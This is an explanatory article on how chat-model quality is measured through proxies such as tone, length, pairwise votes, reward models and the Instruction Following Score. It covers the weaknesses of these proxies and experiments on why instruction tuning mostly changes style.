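# Proxy metrics for chat-model quality: conversational style and genuine helpfulness

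## Tone, instruction following and helpfulness, and the proxies used to measure them

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to answer requests typed in ordinary language. Anyone who builds, buys or studies one wants to know whether it gets people's tasks done. Measuring this takes work, because someone has to define success, know the right outcome and check for it. Developers and researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are easier to measure and stand in for the quantity that matters. These include whether a reply sounds like an answer, how long and well formatted it is, and whether people or other models prefer it to another reply.

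The proxies have a real basis because the training that makes a language model useful as an assistant also changes how it sounds. A model that sounds like a helpful assistant is therefore often one. How developers make a chat model helps explain why the two go together and why one can occur without the other.

### From base model to chat model

A chat model starts as a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. The base model learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this skill as the source of everything the model knows, but the skill does not make the model answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list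 of quiz questions is a plausible piece of text. In a real example from Lambert, two models received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and both supplied the answer, George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, then ran on into governors, online gambling law and facts about the calendar, while Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, stopped after two sentences.

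Instruction tuning is the first step away from this. Developers train the base model further, still on next-token prediction, but only on instructions paired with good responses. A chat template, a fixed pattern of markers, separates the user's text from the assistant's. Training usually ignores the model's prediction errors on the user's text, so the model learns to write responses rather than requests. The change comes quickly. In an exercise Lambert sets readers, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

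*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for the next stage, training on preferences, with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT later used. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses for the instruction-tuning stage and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a set of 33,000. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number predicting how well people would like that reply. Finally, the chat model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chat model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or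 RLHF.

Training recipes have expanded considerably since 2022. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Since late 2024, many have added a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one model.

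Preference training is still used, and Lambert describes it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He adds that the reply labelers choose is often not correct, because it only has to be better than the alternatives. A chat model trained this way has therefore already been optimized for a proxy metric.

### Four properties of a reply

People use "helpful" loosely, and a good deal of confusion about chat models comes from running four different things together.

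A reply has a conversational tone when it addresses the user rather than continuing the user's text. Tone is part of surface style, along with length, formatting, warmth and expressed confidence. These features can change while the content of a reply stays the same. Instruction following means doing what the request asks, including meeting its stated constraints. Some writers use the term more broadly; *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of base models, also counts correct answers and completed tasks. The narrower sense is more useful for classifying metrics because it allows for a reply that follows the instructions but is wrong.

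Perceived helpfulness is how useful a user or judge says a reply is. Task success is whether the user's task was done correctly, measured by a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the reply.

The InstructGPT study shows how easily perceived helpfulness can stand in for task success. Ouyang and colleagues took "helpful" to mean that a model should help users solve their task, but their main metric was labeler preference, which measures perceived helpfulness. They acknowledged that the labelers, who had not written most of the prompts, could misjudge what the user wanted. They also asked labelers to mark separately whether a reply attempted the right task, met the stated constraints, invented facts or was unsuitable for a customer assistant, among other things.

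Labelers' overall preferences generally agreed with the separate measures of quality. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its base model, about 85% of the time, and the preference-trained models also scored better on each separate measure. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the rate of invented information was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for the preference-trained models.

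But the same study also found that preference training lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training, and labeler preference, the main metric, hardly changed. A model could therefore lose or regain measurable ability with little change in that metric.

### Four replies to one request

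An invented example illustrates the differences. A user types, "I'm writing a quiz. What is the capital of Australia? Answer in fewer than 25 words." A program can check the word limit, and anyone can look up the capital. The user might receive any of four replies.

- Warm and correct: "What fun, a quiz! The capital of Australia is Canberra. Happy to help with more questions."
- Warm and wrong: the same words, with Sydney in place of Canberra.
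- Curt and correct: "Canberra."
- A mere continuation: "What is the capital of New Zealand? Answer in fewer than 25 words."

| Measure | Warm, correct | Warm, wrong | Curt, correct | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tone | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Word limit alone | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Instruction following | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Length in words | 16 | 16 | 1 | 13 |
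| Rank from a voter who does not know the answer | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| Rank from a voter who knows the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Task success | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Tone separates only the continuation from the other replies. Checking the word limit alone doesn't separate it, because the continuation happens to be short enough to pass. Length is an even worse proxy, because ranking longer replies higher would put the continuation above the right answer.

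The two rows for voters are assumptions, and real voters may behave differently. But part of the first assumption is hard to avoid, because the two warm replies differ by only one word, and a voter who does not know the capital of Australia and does not look it up has no basis for choosing between them. People often consult a chat model because they do not know the answer.

Lambert argues that style is part of how people take in information, and that a model that is more pleasant to use gives them something of value. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a voter who prefers a warm, correct reply to the single word "Canberra" is not making a mistake. Votes become a poor measure of helpfulness when warmth leads voters to rank a reply that says Sydney above one that says Canberra.

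### The measuring tools

The most common way to measure perceived helpfulness is the pairwise vote, in which a person picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public system. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, votes, and then learns which models wrote them. The designers chose comparisons over scores out of ten because it is difficult to get a large crowd of strangers to use the same grading scale. The site, now called Arena, had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024.

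Votes on pairs do not by themselves give a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns them into one strength score per model. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose B has a score of 0 and A a score of 1.1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.33), or 0.75, so A should win three votes in four. Now add a model C with a score of 2.2. It should also beat A three times in four, and it should beat B about nine times in ten, even if nobody has ever compared C with B. In practice the calculation runs the other way: statisticians start from the votes and look for the scores that fit them best. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction.

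Reward models usually rest on the same formula, with scores attached to single replies instead of whole models. Suppose labelers prefer the Sydney reply to the bare "Canberra." in three comparisons out of four. The best-fitting scores for that pair put Sydney 1.1 points ahead, and reinforcement learning would then push the chat model towards replies like it. The formula contains preferences and no reasons for them. (Style control, which adds features such as length to the regression, is an attempt to separate some of the reasons out.)

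Votes can also be a poor measure of helpfulness, because people often pick a winner even when the prompt contains no task. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined about 135,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting. Voters picked a winner for 79% of these prompts. Jung and colleagues interpret these choices as arbitrary noise, though some may equally have reflected a preference for one model's manner.

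An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares replies. It costs far less than a crowd of human raters and can score thousands of replies in the time a person needs for a few. When evaluators use it to imitate human preference, however, they are approximating a measure that is itself only a proxy for quality, and the judge can miss the error about Sydney just as a human voter can.

Direct measures check the outcome itself, such as whether an answer is correct, a constraint is met or a job is finished. They are the usual choice in research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for models) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 81% used exact matching against a known answer for at least part of their scoring, compared with 17% for LLM judges and 13% for human ratings. The case for votes is that exact matching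 works for only some tasks. Chiang and colleagues observed that for many complex requests a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist.

Direct measures have their own weaknesses. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, so a correct answer on the test may be weak evidence that the model can complete a real job. About a fifth required a particular output format, which can cause a model to fail. A strict scorer that accepts only the city's name would pass "Canberra." and fail the warm correct reply, so friendliness would lower a score meant to measure knowledge.

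Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. The concept applies to vote counts as well as exam scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks matter only as a means of estimating what a model can do.

### Three ways a proxy fails

A conversational tone is necessary for a good reply but not sufficient. Every satisfactory reply to the quiz request answers it rather than continuing it, so failing on tone is good evidence that something is wrong, but passing is weak evidence of quality, as Sydney shows. *Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier that detects conversational tone, describes tone as necessary but not sufficient, and leaves the quality of responses out of its scope. Such a proxy can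 distinguish a base model from a chat model but is no longer useful once every model under comparison passes.

A proxy can also be confounded, meaning that it correlates with its target because something else drives both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality across ordinary replies, and a reward model may learn to use it as a feature. Choosing replies by length then yields longer replies that are no better, because padding adds words without adding information.

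Finally, a proxy can stop tracking its target once people select for it. This is Goodhart's law, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Confounding is one cause, but not the only one. For example, offers of further help might at first come mainly from the better models, and voters might learn to like them. If developers then train for votes, all their models will make such offers, and voters will no longer be able to use the offers to tell which model is better. The problem may be invisible while selection is weak, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, and appear only when selection is strong enough to produce cases unlike those in which the correlation held. So if votes were found to agree with task success before anyone trained for votes, that check has to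 be repeated afterwards.

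## A metric built on tone: the Instruction Following Score

In 2023, AlShikh and colleagues at Writer, a company that builds its own language models, created a numerical measure of conversational tone. They began with a thought experiment in which every model sits behind the same closed interface, so nobody knows which are base models and which have been instruction-tuned. Knowledge tests may not distinguish the two, because light tuning can leave knowledge scores nearly unchanged. They argued that the simplest approach is to chat with each model and judge the tone of its responses.

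The Instruction Following Score is the share of a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts that a classifier labels "answer-like" rather than "continuation-like". The paper that introduced the metric first defines it as the ratio of answers to continuations, so 75 answers and 25 continuations would score 3, but its published figures use the share, which would be 0.75. The paper also treats "conversational tone" and "instruction following tone" as the same thing, which causes most of the metric's problems.

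### How the score works

The team needed both answers and continuations to train the classifier, but chat datasets contain only answers, so they made continuations by cutting up chats. They took the first request and response from each chat in OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats written by volunteers, joined the two into one text and cut it at various points. Cutting at the join gives a request and its answer. Cutting earlier leaves only part of the request as the prompt, and the output begins with the rest, as if a model had finished the user's sentence.

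The pieces combine into six pairs of prompt and output. In the paper's example, the question is "What if people had 40 legs?" and the answer is a joke about human centipedes who always win at Twister.

| Prompt | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What if people had 40 legs? | The joke | 1 |
| What if | A request for more context | 1 |
| What if | people had 40 legs? | 0 |
| What if | people had 40 legs? Then the joke | 0 |
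| What if people had 40 legs? | What if people had 3 eyes? | 0 |
| What if people had 40 legs? | What if people had 3 eyes? Then an answer to that | 0 |

A label of 1 means the output looks like one side of a conversation. An output that starts by finishing the user's sentence always gets a 0, even when a good answer follows.

The team then trained the classifier, a version of the language model BERT, on the outputs without their prompts. It was right on 97.0% of held-out examples. Of the outputs it classified as answers, 98.3% were answers, and it identified 92.5% of all the answers.

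The team scored each model by giving it 7,340 prompts, about half complete requests and half fragments, and running the classifier on its output. The algorithm that cut the fragments was rough, so some of them were complete sentences.

### What the models scored

The models date from 2019 to 2023, and none is close to the current state of the art. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Trained to follow instructions? | Complete requests | Fragments | Overall score |
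|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| davinci | no | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-7B | no | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-13B | no | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA-33B | no | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-7B with a prompt suffix | no | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| text-davinci-003 | yes | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | yes | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

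(The paper's main list gives LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B scores of 0.81 and 0.74. Those figures match its results for the same models with the suffix added, so the table here uses the unprompted results that the paper reports separately.)

Most of the scores in the table are what AlShikh and colleagues expected. Apart from GPT-2, the base models score around 0.3, and the two newest chat models score around 0.9. But the score was little help in comparing models that had already learned to reply. GPT-3.5-turbo scored slightly higher than GPT-4, a much stronger model, and the team found no clear gap between models with only instruction tuning and those that also had preference training.

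More surprisingly, adding a suffix raises LLaMA-7B's score from 0.34 to 0.75, well above text-davinci-003's, without changing the model. The suffix is short text added after the user's words to mark where the response should begin. Base models are trained on many documents in which answers follow questions, and the suffix makes the prompt look like one of them. The score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so anyone comparing two models on it has to hold the prompt format constant, or at least report it.

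### Where tone and instruction following come apart

GPT-2, a base model from 2019, scores 0.68. That is higher than the 0.62 scored by text-davinci-003, a far stronger model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

The fragments account for the reversal. On complete requests text-davinci-003 leads by 0.88 to 0.70, but when the prompt stops in mid-sentence it usually finishes the sentence, which the metric counts as a failure, though users may not. Someone who types "Once upon a time" may well want a story, in which case a model that continues it is more useful than one that asks for more context. The authors suggest that the gap between the scores for complete and fragmentary prompts is the best sign of a base model, but that test also fails on GPT-2, whose gap is only 0.03, smaller than GPT-4's.

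GPT-2's high score even on complete requests is harder to explain. The classifier's three validation figures together imply that it mistook fewer than 1% of the held-out continuations for answers, yet it accepted about two thirds of GPT-2's outputs as answers. GPT-2 may have answered that often, but the published examples suggest it is more likely that the continuations made by cutting are easy to spot. One begins "it fly so fast?" and another begins "agent?", so a classifier could do well by detecting stray sentence endings and question marks. Fluent but irrelevant statements from a base model would contain neither, so the classifier could mistake them for answers.

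The score's main technical weakness is that the team checked the classifier against cut-up human writing and then used it on text from language models, without reporting how often it agreed with people about that text. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) validates a different tone metric more carefully. Its score measures human-like tone by comparing the probability GPT-2 assigns to a text after "He said" or "She said" with the probability it assigns after "It said". Four annotators judged whether samples of model output and web text sounded human, and the scores differed in the expected direction. This kind of validation shows only that a metric measures tone. When Cheng and colleagues applied their metric to more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets, they found that people generally preferred the less human-like replies.

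The labelling rule itself is flawed, and a better classifier wouldn't fix it. Suppose a program ignores its input and always writes, "It seems like your question is incomplete", followed by a request for details. The rule would label every response 1, so the program would get a perfect score and beat GPT-4 without doing what users asked. But if a user types, "Finish this question: What if people", the reply "had 40 legs?" is labelled 0, even though it does exactly what the user requested.

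The score also doesn't depend on whether a response is factually correct. One of the paper's examples of an answer-like response states that cut onions release sulfuric acid, but the irritant is a different sulfur compound. The label is correct because the sentence has the form of an answer. The classifier would have no way to penalize the error or to detect that the user had asked about something other than onions.

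None of this contradicts AlShikh and colleagues' caveat, in the body of their paper, that tone is necessary but not sufficient. The problem is the metric's name and how they advertise it. In the abstract, they introduce a metric that detects a model's "ability to follow instructions". In a summary on Writer's website, they present it as a clear metric for gauging performance at following instructions and leave out the caveat. A developer who read only the summary could easily take a score of 0.9 to mean that a model does what users ask nine times in ten.

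### A signal to stop training

The paper's main practical proposal was to use the score to decide when to stop instruction tuning. This is a form of early stopping, a standard machine learning technique in which training ends once some measure stops improving. The aim was to teach a base model to reply while otherwise changing it as little as possible.

The team tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on about 410,000 examples from GPT4All, a dataset of instructions and responses, and tracked the score as they went. It levelled off between 0.9 and 0.95 after roughly 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data. (The next section takes up why so little training is enough to produce a new tone, and why compliance tends to arrive with it.)

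To see what else was changing, the researchers created a second metric, ObjecQA, which consists of 100 questions that invite a preference, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. GPT-3.5-turbo, as the LLM judge, classified each reply as subjective if it picked a side, or objective if it set out the options or said the choice depends on the person. Models score higher when they show no strong preferences. Both LLaMA models made most of their gains on ObjecQA after 8,000 examples, and they kept improving long after their tone had stopped changing. The researchers call the first phase "format-infusion" and the second "knowledge-infusion". They argue that a developer who stops between the two gets a model that talks like an assistant but otherwise stays close to its base model.

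The experiment does show that tone settles early while other behaviour goes on changing. But calling the second phase "knowledge-infusion" overstates what the experiment shows. A model that stops answering "cats" and starts answering "it depends" has not obviously learned or forgotten any facts, and many developers would count the change as an improvement. The authors admit that their choice of objectivity was arbitrary. The proposal needed a test of knowledge or skill before and after the plateau to show that stopping there preserves something valuable.

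The plateau may also be partly due to the classifier. A classifier that recognizes 92.5% of answers would give about 0.925 to a model that answered every time, which is in the middle of the range where the LLaMA models leveled off. The error rate on model text must be somewhat different, since GPT-4 scored 0.97 on complete requests. Still, a flat curve near the top of the scale could mean either that the model has finished learning to reply or that the classifier can't detect further progress.

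The case for stopping training early drew on *LIMA* (2023), which proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, little is lost by stopping once the model has learned the format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found otherwise for tasks that need reasoning. After training on only 100 examples, models made far fewer style and format mistakes on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. At a glance, they might have seemed able to do the tasks, but their answers were still wrong. Their reasoning kept improving with more examples, so a developer who watched only the tone would have stopped training too soon.

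Stopping early is a more reasonable policy when a later training stage will teach the skill directly. The 2023 proposal had no such stage. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports experiments on OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, in which a first stage of tuning taught only the form of a response. This was enough for reasoning to improve during the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded verifiable outcomes. However, results from one small model are weak evidence for larger ones.

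### Readability as a measure of tone

Other researchers have given the phrase "conversational tone" a quite different meaning. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted replies that sound natural when a voice assistant reads them aloud. They counted a reply as conversational if its Flesch reading-ease score was at least 60. The formula is

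score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

so short sentences and short words raise the score. Nothing else affects it.

The two metrics rank the outputs in the 40-legs example in opposite order. The joke is one sentence of 22 words and 32 syllables, if "40" counts as one syllable, as the formula's rules require. It scores 206.8 − 22.3 − 123.1, or about 61, just enough to count as conversational. The continuation "What if people had 3 eyes?" has 6 words and 7 syllables and scores 102. The formula therefore rates the continuation as far more "conversational" than the joke, although the continuation's Instruction Following Score is 0 and the joke's is 1. Swapping Sydney for Canberra in the quiz reply would change the syllable count by at most one.

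The threshold is also lower than the formula's inventor would have chosen. Flesch's *How to Write Plain English* gives 60 as the minimum for plain English and 80 for conversational English aimed at consumers. According to DuBay's *The Principles of Readability* (2004), the formula Flesch published in 1948 had two parts. The first measured reading ease. The second was closer to a measure of conversation, and estimated human interest by counting personal words, such as pronouns and names, along with quotations, exclamations and incomplete sentences. Most software and this study use only the reading ease part.

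Marquardt and Brule started with a small Llama model and two OpenAI models, all of which could already chat. They explicitly instructed the models to use a natural, conversational tone and write replies with a Flesch score above 60. Only 23% to 46% of replies scored that high. After further training on 9,000 question-and-answer pairs, about 97% did, and for most configurations 100 pairs were enough to produce large gains. When asked about the advantage of an automated system for testing and releasing software, GPT-4o mini at first described more reliable and efficient delivery, and its reply scored 34. The tuned version explained that the system "automates the boring stuff", and its reply scored 75.

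This is a direct and fairly convincing measure of whether models met a stated readability target. It is weaker evidence about conversation, because the authors had used the same formula to select the training answers, keeping only those that scored 75 or more, and the models learned to write like those answers. To check that content survived, the authors used numerical representations of each reply and the expected answer to compare their meaning, and found that similarity rose slightly. But the expected answers were also in the simplified style, so some of the rise may come from style. Two texts can also score as close in meaning when one of them has a crucial fact wrong. Restack, which sells software for deploying such models, sponsored the study.

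Models trained as conversational assistants often fail this test of conversational tone, and linguists have found something similar by better methods. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The base versions of Llama 3 used most of these at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions wrote denser prose with more nouns, and GPT-4o turned verbs and adjectives into nouns about twice as often as people did. Continuing a text differs from answering a question, so the results may not apply exactly to chat, but they suggest that instruction tuning can make a model sound less like someone talking even as it makes the model more likely to answer the user.

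### What a tone metric is still good for

A tone classifier is easy to run and can be useful for a narrow purpose. If a chat model suddenly starts continuing its users' questions, it probably has a broken chat template or a failed training run, and the classifier could catch this across thousands of replies before anyone had graded them. Other tests are needed to check whether replies respect a word limit or a required format. IFEval, for example, uses a program to check stated constraints.

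Researchers have also used tone before training begins. Reinforcement learning can improve a base model only if the model sometimes produces a right answer to reward, so it helps to find a prompt format that gets the model to answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each response was in an answering format, regardless of quality, or continued the text. They chose a template for each model based on the share of responses in an answering format. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the template framed the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

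They were right to measure correctness separately. With no template, the Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the time, but one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, got only 69% of the problems right on MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

The Qwen result also undermines the thought experiment behind the Instruction Following Score. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the base models on text that joined questions to their answers, so the models learned to reply before any instruction tuning. If so, someone chatting with these base models through a closed interface would mistake them for tuned ones.

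## Training experiments: why tone and instruction following arrive together

The text a base model learns from contains many requests followed by responses, so the model learns what an appropriate answer looks like even though it rarely produces one. Instruction tuning makes an answer the most likely continuation. This one change gives the model both the tone of an assistant and much of its ability to follow instructions, so the tone is a good sign that the change has happened.

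The experiments behind this account also explain why tone is a poor guide to anything else.

### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their chat versions one token at a time. They gave the chat model a request and recorded its answer, taking the most probable token at every step. For each position in that answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the chat model's next token. They call the difference between the two models' predictions a token distribution shift. The table gives their averages for Llama-2-7B and its chat version over 1,000 requests.

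| Type of position | Rank of the chat model's token in the base model's list | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1st | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2nd or 3rd | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4th or lower | 7.8% |

Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In an answer that named the Chihuahua, for example, the breed was also the base model's first choice, as were most details of its weight and length. The shifted tokens were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and "Remember", or they began a refusal. They were more common near the start of an answer.

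The start of an answer matters because the model generates each new token from the text so far. Lin and colleagues found that a base model could produce a fluent answer if given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". They then tried a longer prompt containing a general instruction and three example exchanges in a polished style. With this prompt and no further training, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the chat versions on ratings from GPT-4.

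The base model always received the chat model's answer up to the token it was predicting, so the 77.7% is not the share of the answer it would have written unaided. The share of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how hard the change is to learn. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

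Later work shows that training can shift few tokens and still change more than style. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same analysis to continued pretraining, which is meant to add knowledge of a new domain, and found that only about 2% to 6% of tokens shifted. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared two ways of training models to reason. Supervised training on examples shifted 5.5% of positions and left 78.9% unshifted, close to the 2023 figures, and many of the changes concerned formatting and description. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens, but they were mostly words used in calculation and reasoning. The evidence that instruction tuning is largely about style therefore has to come from which words change and from experiments that change only those words.

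### Nudging a base model

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) changed only those words. It first found that base models have low confidence at the positions where chat models differ from them. When Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on school mathematics problems, its chat version had a different top token more than 90% of the time. Low confidence could therefore show where to intervene.

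In this method, a large base model writes the answer until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold. A much smaller chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The small model writes about 10% of the output. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Model family | Large base model | Small chat model | The two combined | Large chat model |
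|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

These are direct measures of correctness, so the borrowed words did more than improve the tone. A seemingly stylistic phrase can determine whether a model reasons before it answers. In one example, Llama-2-70B got a subtraction problem wrong when it answered immediately. When the small model contributed words including "So, let's", the large model then worked through the steps and reached the right answer.

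The base models scored low because a request without examples did not bring out the mathematical ability they already had. Gemma-2-27B solved only 6.7% of problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while its chat version solved 85.4%. But *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports that a smaller base model, Gemma-2-9B, solved 70% when the prompt included eight worked examples.

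Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source of the extra words, work that first appeared in the paper *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025). Yang measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Chat models have a lower branching factor than base models, and adding a few stylistic words lowered the base model's too. Most of these words were added early in the answer. Yang was testing how the range of possible outputs narrows, so the result supports the proposed mechanism but adds no evidence on whether answers become more correct.

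### Instruction following without instructions

If base models already connect requests with suitable responses, tuning them on responses alone should work. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset with each instruction left blank, though Hewitt had expected the model to produce nonsense.

They compared the result with the same model tuned on the full pairs. An LLM judge chose between the two models' replies, so equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The model trained only on responses won 43.3%, against 2.4% for the untuned base model. Fewer than 10% of the responses began by restating the request, which could have shown the model how requests and responses are connected. Rewriting the data to remove most of these restatements made almost no difference.

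Llama-2's original training data might have included instruction data, as Qwen's may have, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any. Its win rate was 43.7%.

To find out what the base models had learned, they devised a response-ranking test. It takes two unrelated requests, each with its own response, and checks whether

P(own response | request) > P(other response | request)

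where P is the probability that the model gives to a response after reading the request. A model that ignored the request would pass half the time. The base version of Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning had not improved the match between requests and responses at all.

This explains how a model can learn to answer questions without seeing any. Suppose a base model is given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" It might assign the highest probability to another quiz question, a lower one to "Canberra", and a far lower one to a plan for three days in Paris. Training on unrelated answers makes quiz questions less probable and answers in general more probable. "Canberra" and the Paris plan both become more probable, but "Canberra" started ahead, so it becomes the most probable continuation.

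The test is easy, though, because the wrong response belongs to an unrelated request, and a model can often pass by matching topics. The result doesn't show that the model would prefer Canberra to Sydney when asked for Australia's capital.

Hewitt and colleagues then showed that the training responses need not even resemble good answers to most requests. They use the term "implicit instruction tuning" for training that yields instruction following without being designed to. When they tuned Llama-2-7B on 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title, it won 22.9% of comparisons with the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Asked how the American states got their names, it replied in ordinary prose. The win rate was 23.7% after training on school mathematics, 16.9% on short Python programs and 14.6% on recipes. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which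 won 2.1% and answered almost every request with more chess moves.

Finally, they dispensed with training and wrote three rules by hand. At each step, the system multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a factor from the rules, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × e^score

Hewitt gives the scores in an online summary of *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*.

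- The score of the token that ends the reply rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens. Its factor is by then about 3.3 million, so the model stops rambling.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed adjustment. The opening bracket of the chat template's markers, for instance, scores −4, which cuts its weight to about a fiftieth.
- Every token already used in the reply scores −1.5, which discourages repetition.

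With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one of them lowered that to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules refers to the content of the request, so any understanding the replies showed must have come from the base model.

All of these win rates came from an LLM judge in AlpacaEval, a test that corrects for length. They measure perceived helpfulness against one rival model, not the share of requests that a model handled well. The rules also act directly on surface features. A reply that stops on time and doesn't repeat itself looks better to a judge whether or not it is right. Hewitt and colleagues print three replies from the rule-based system and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

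An and colleagues tested response-only training on four newer models, using human raters as well as an LLM judge. The raters found 90% of Gemma-2-9B's replies acceptable. But leaving the instructions out of training reduced the share of each request's requirements that the replies met. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of requirements after training on responses alone and 77% after training on full pairs. For Gemma-2-9B the figures were 74% and 79%. One request was for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on responses alone wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Its reply sounds as much like an assistant's as the correct one does, and a reader who had forgotten the details of the request could easily miss the difference.

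### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA*, that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mainly teaches format. ("Alignment" here means training a model to act as an assistant.) If so, a small number of examples should be enough for this later training, and *LIMA* used only 1,000.

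The part about format has held up well. AlShikh and colleagues tracked the Instruction Following Score during training and found that the surface form of replies settled early. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found the same in models trained further on clinical text. At every model size, most of the change in how often the models used each word came early in training. The paper warns that this measure does not indicate response quality.

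Recent evidence also suggests that tuning can bring out a skill without improving it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 models keep track of things in a story. Instruction tuning raised their scores by up to 52 percentage points when they had to answer explicit questions. It brought no improvement on an implicit measure of the same skill, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Direct measures such as question-and-answer tests can therefore show a large gain when only the model's readiness to answer has changed.

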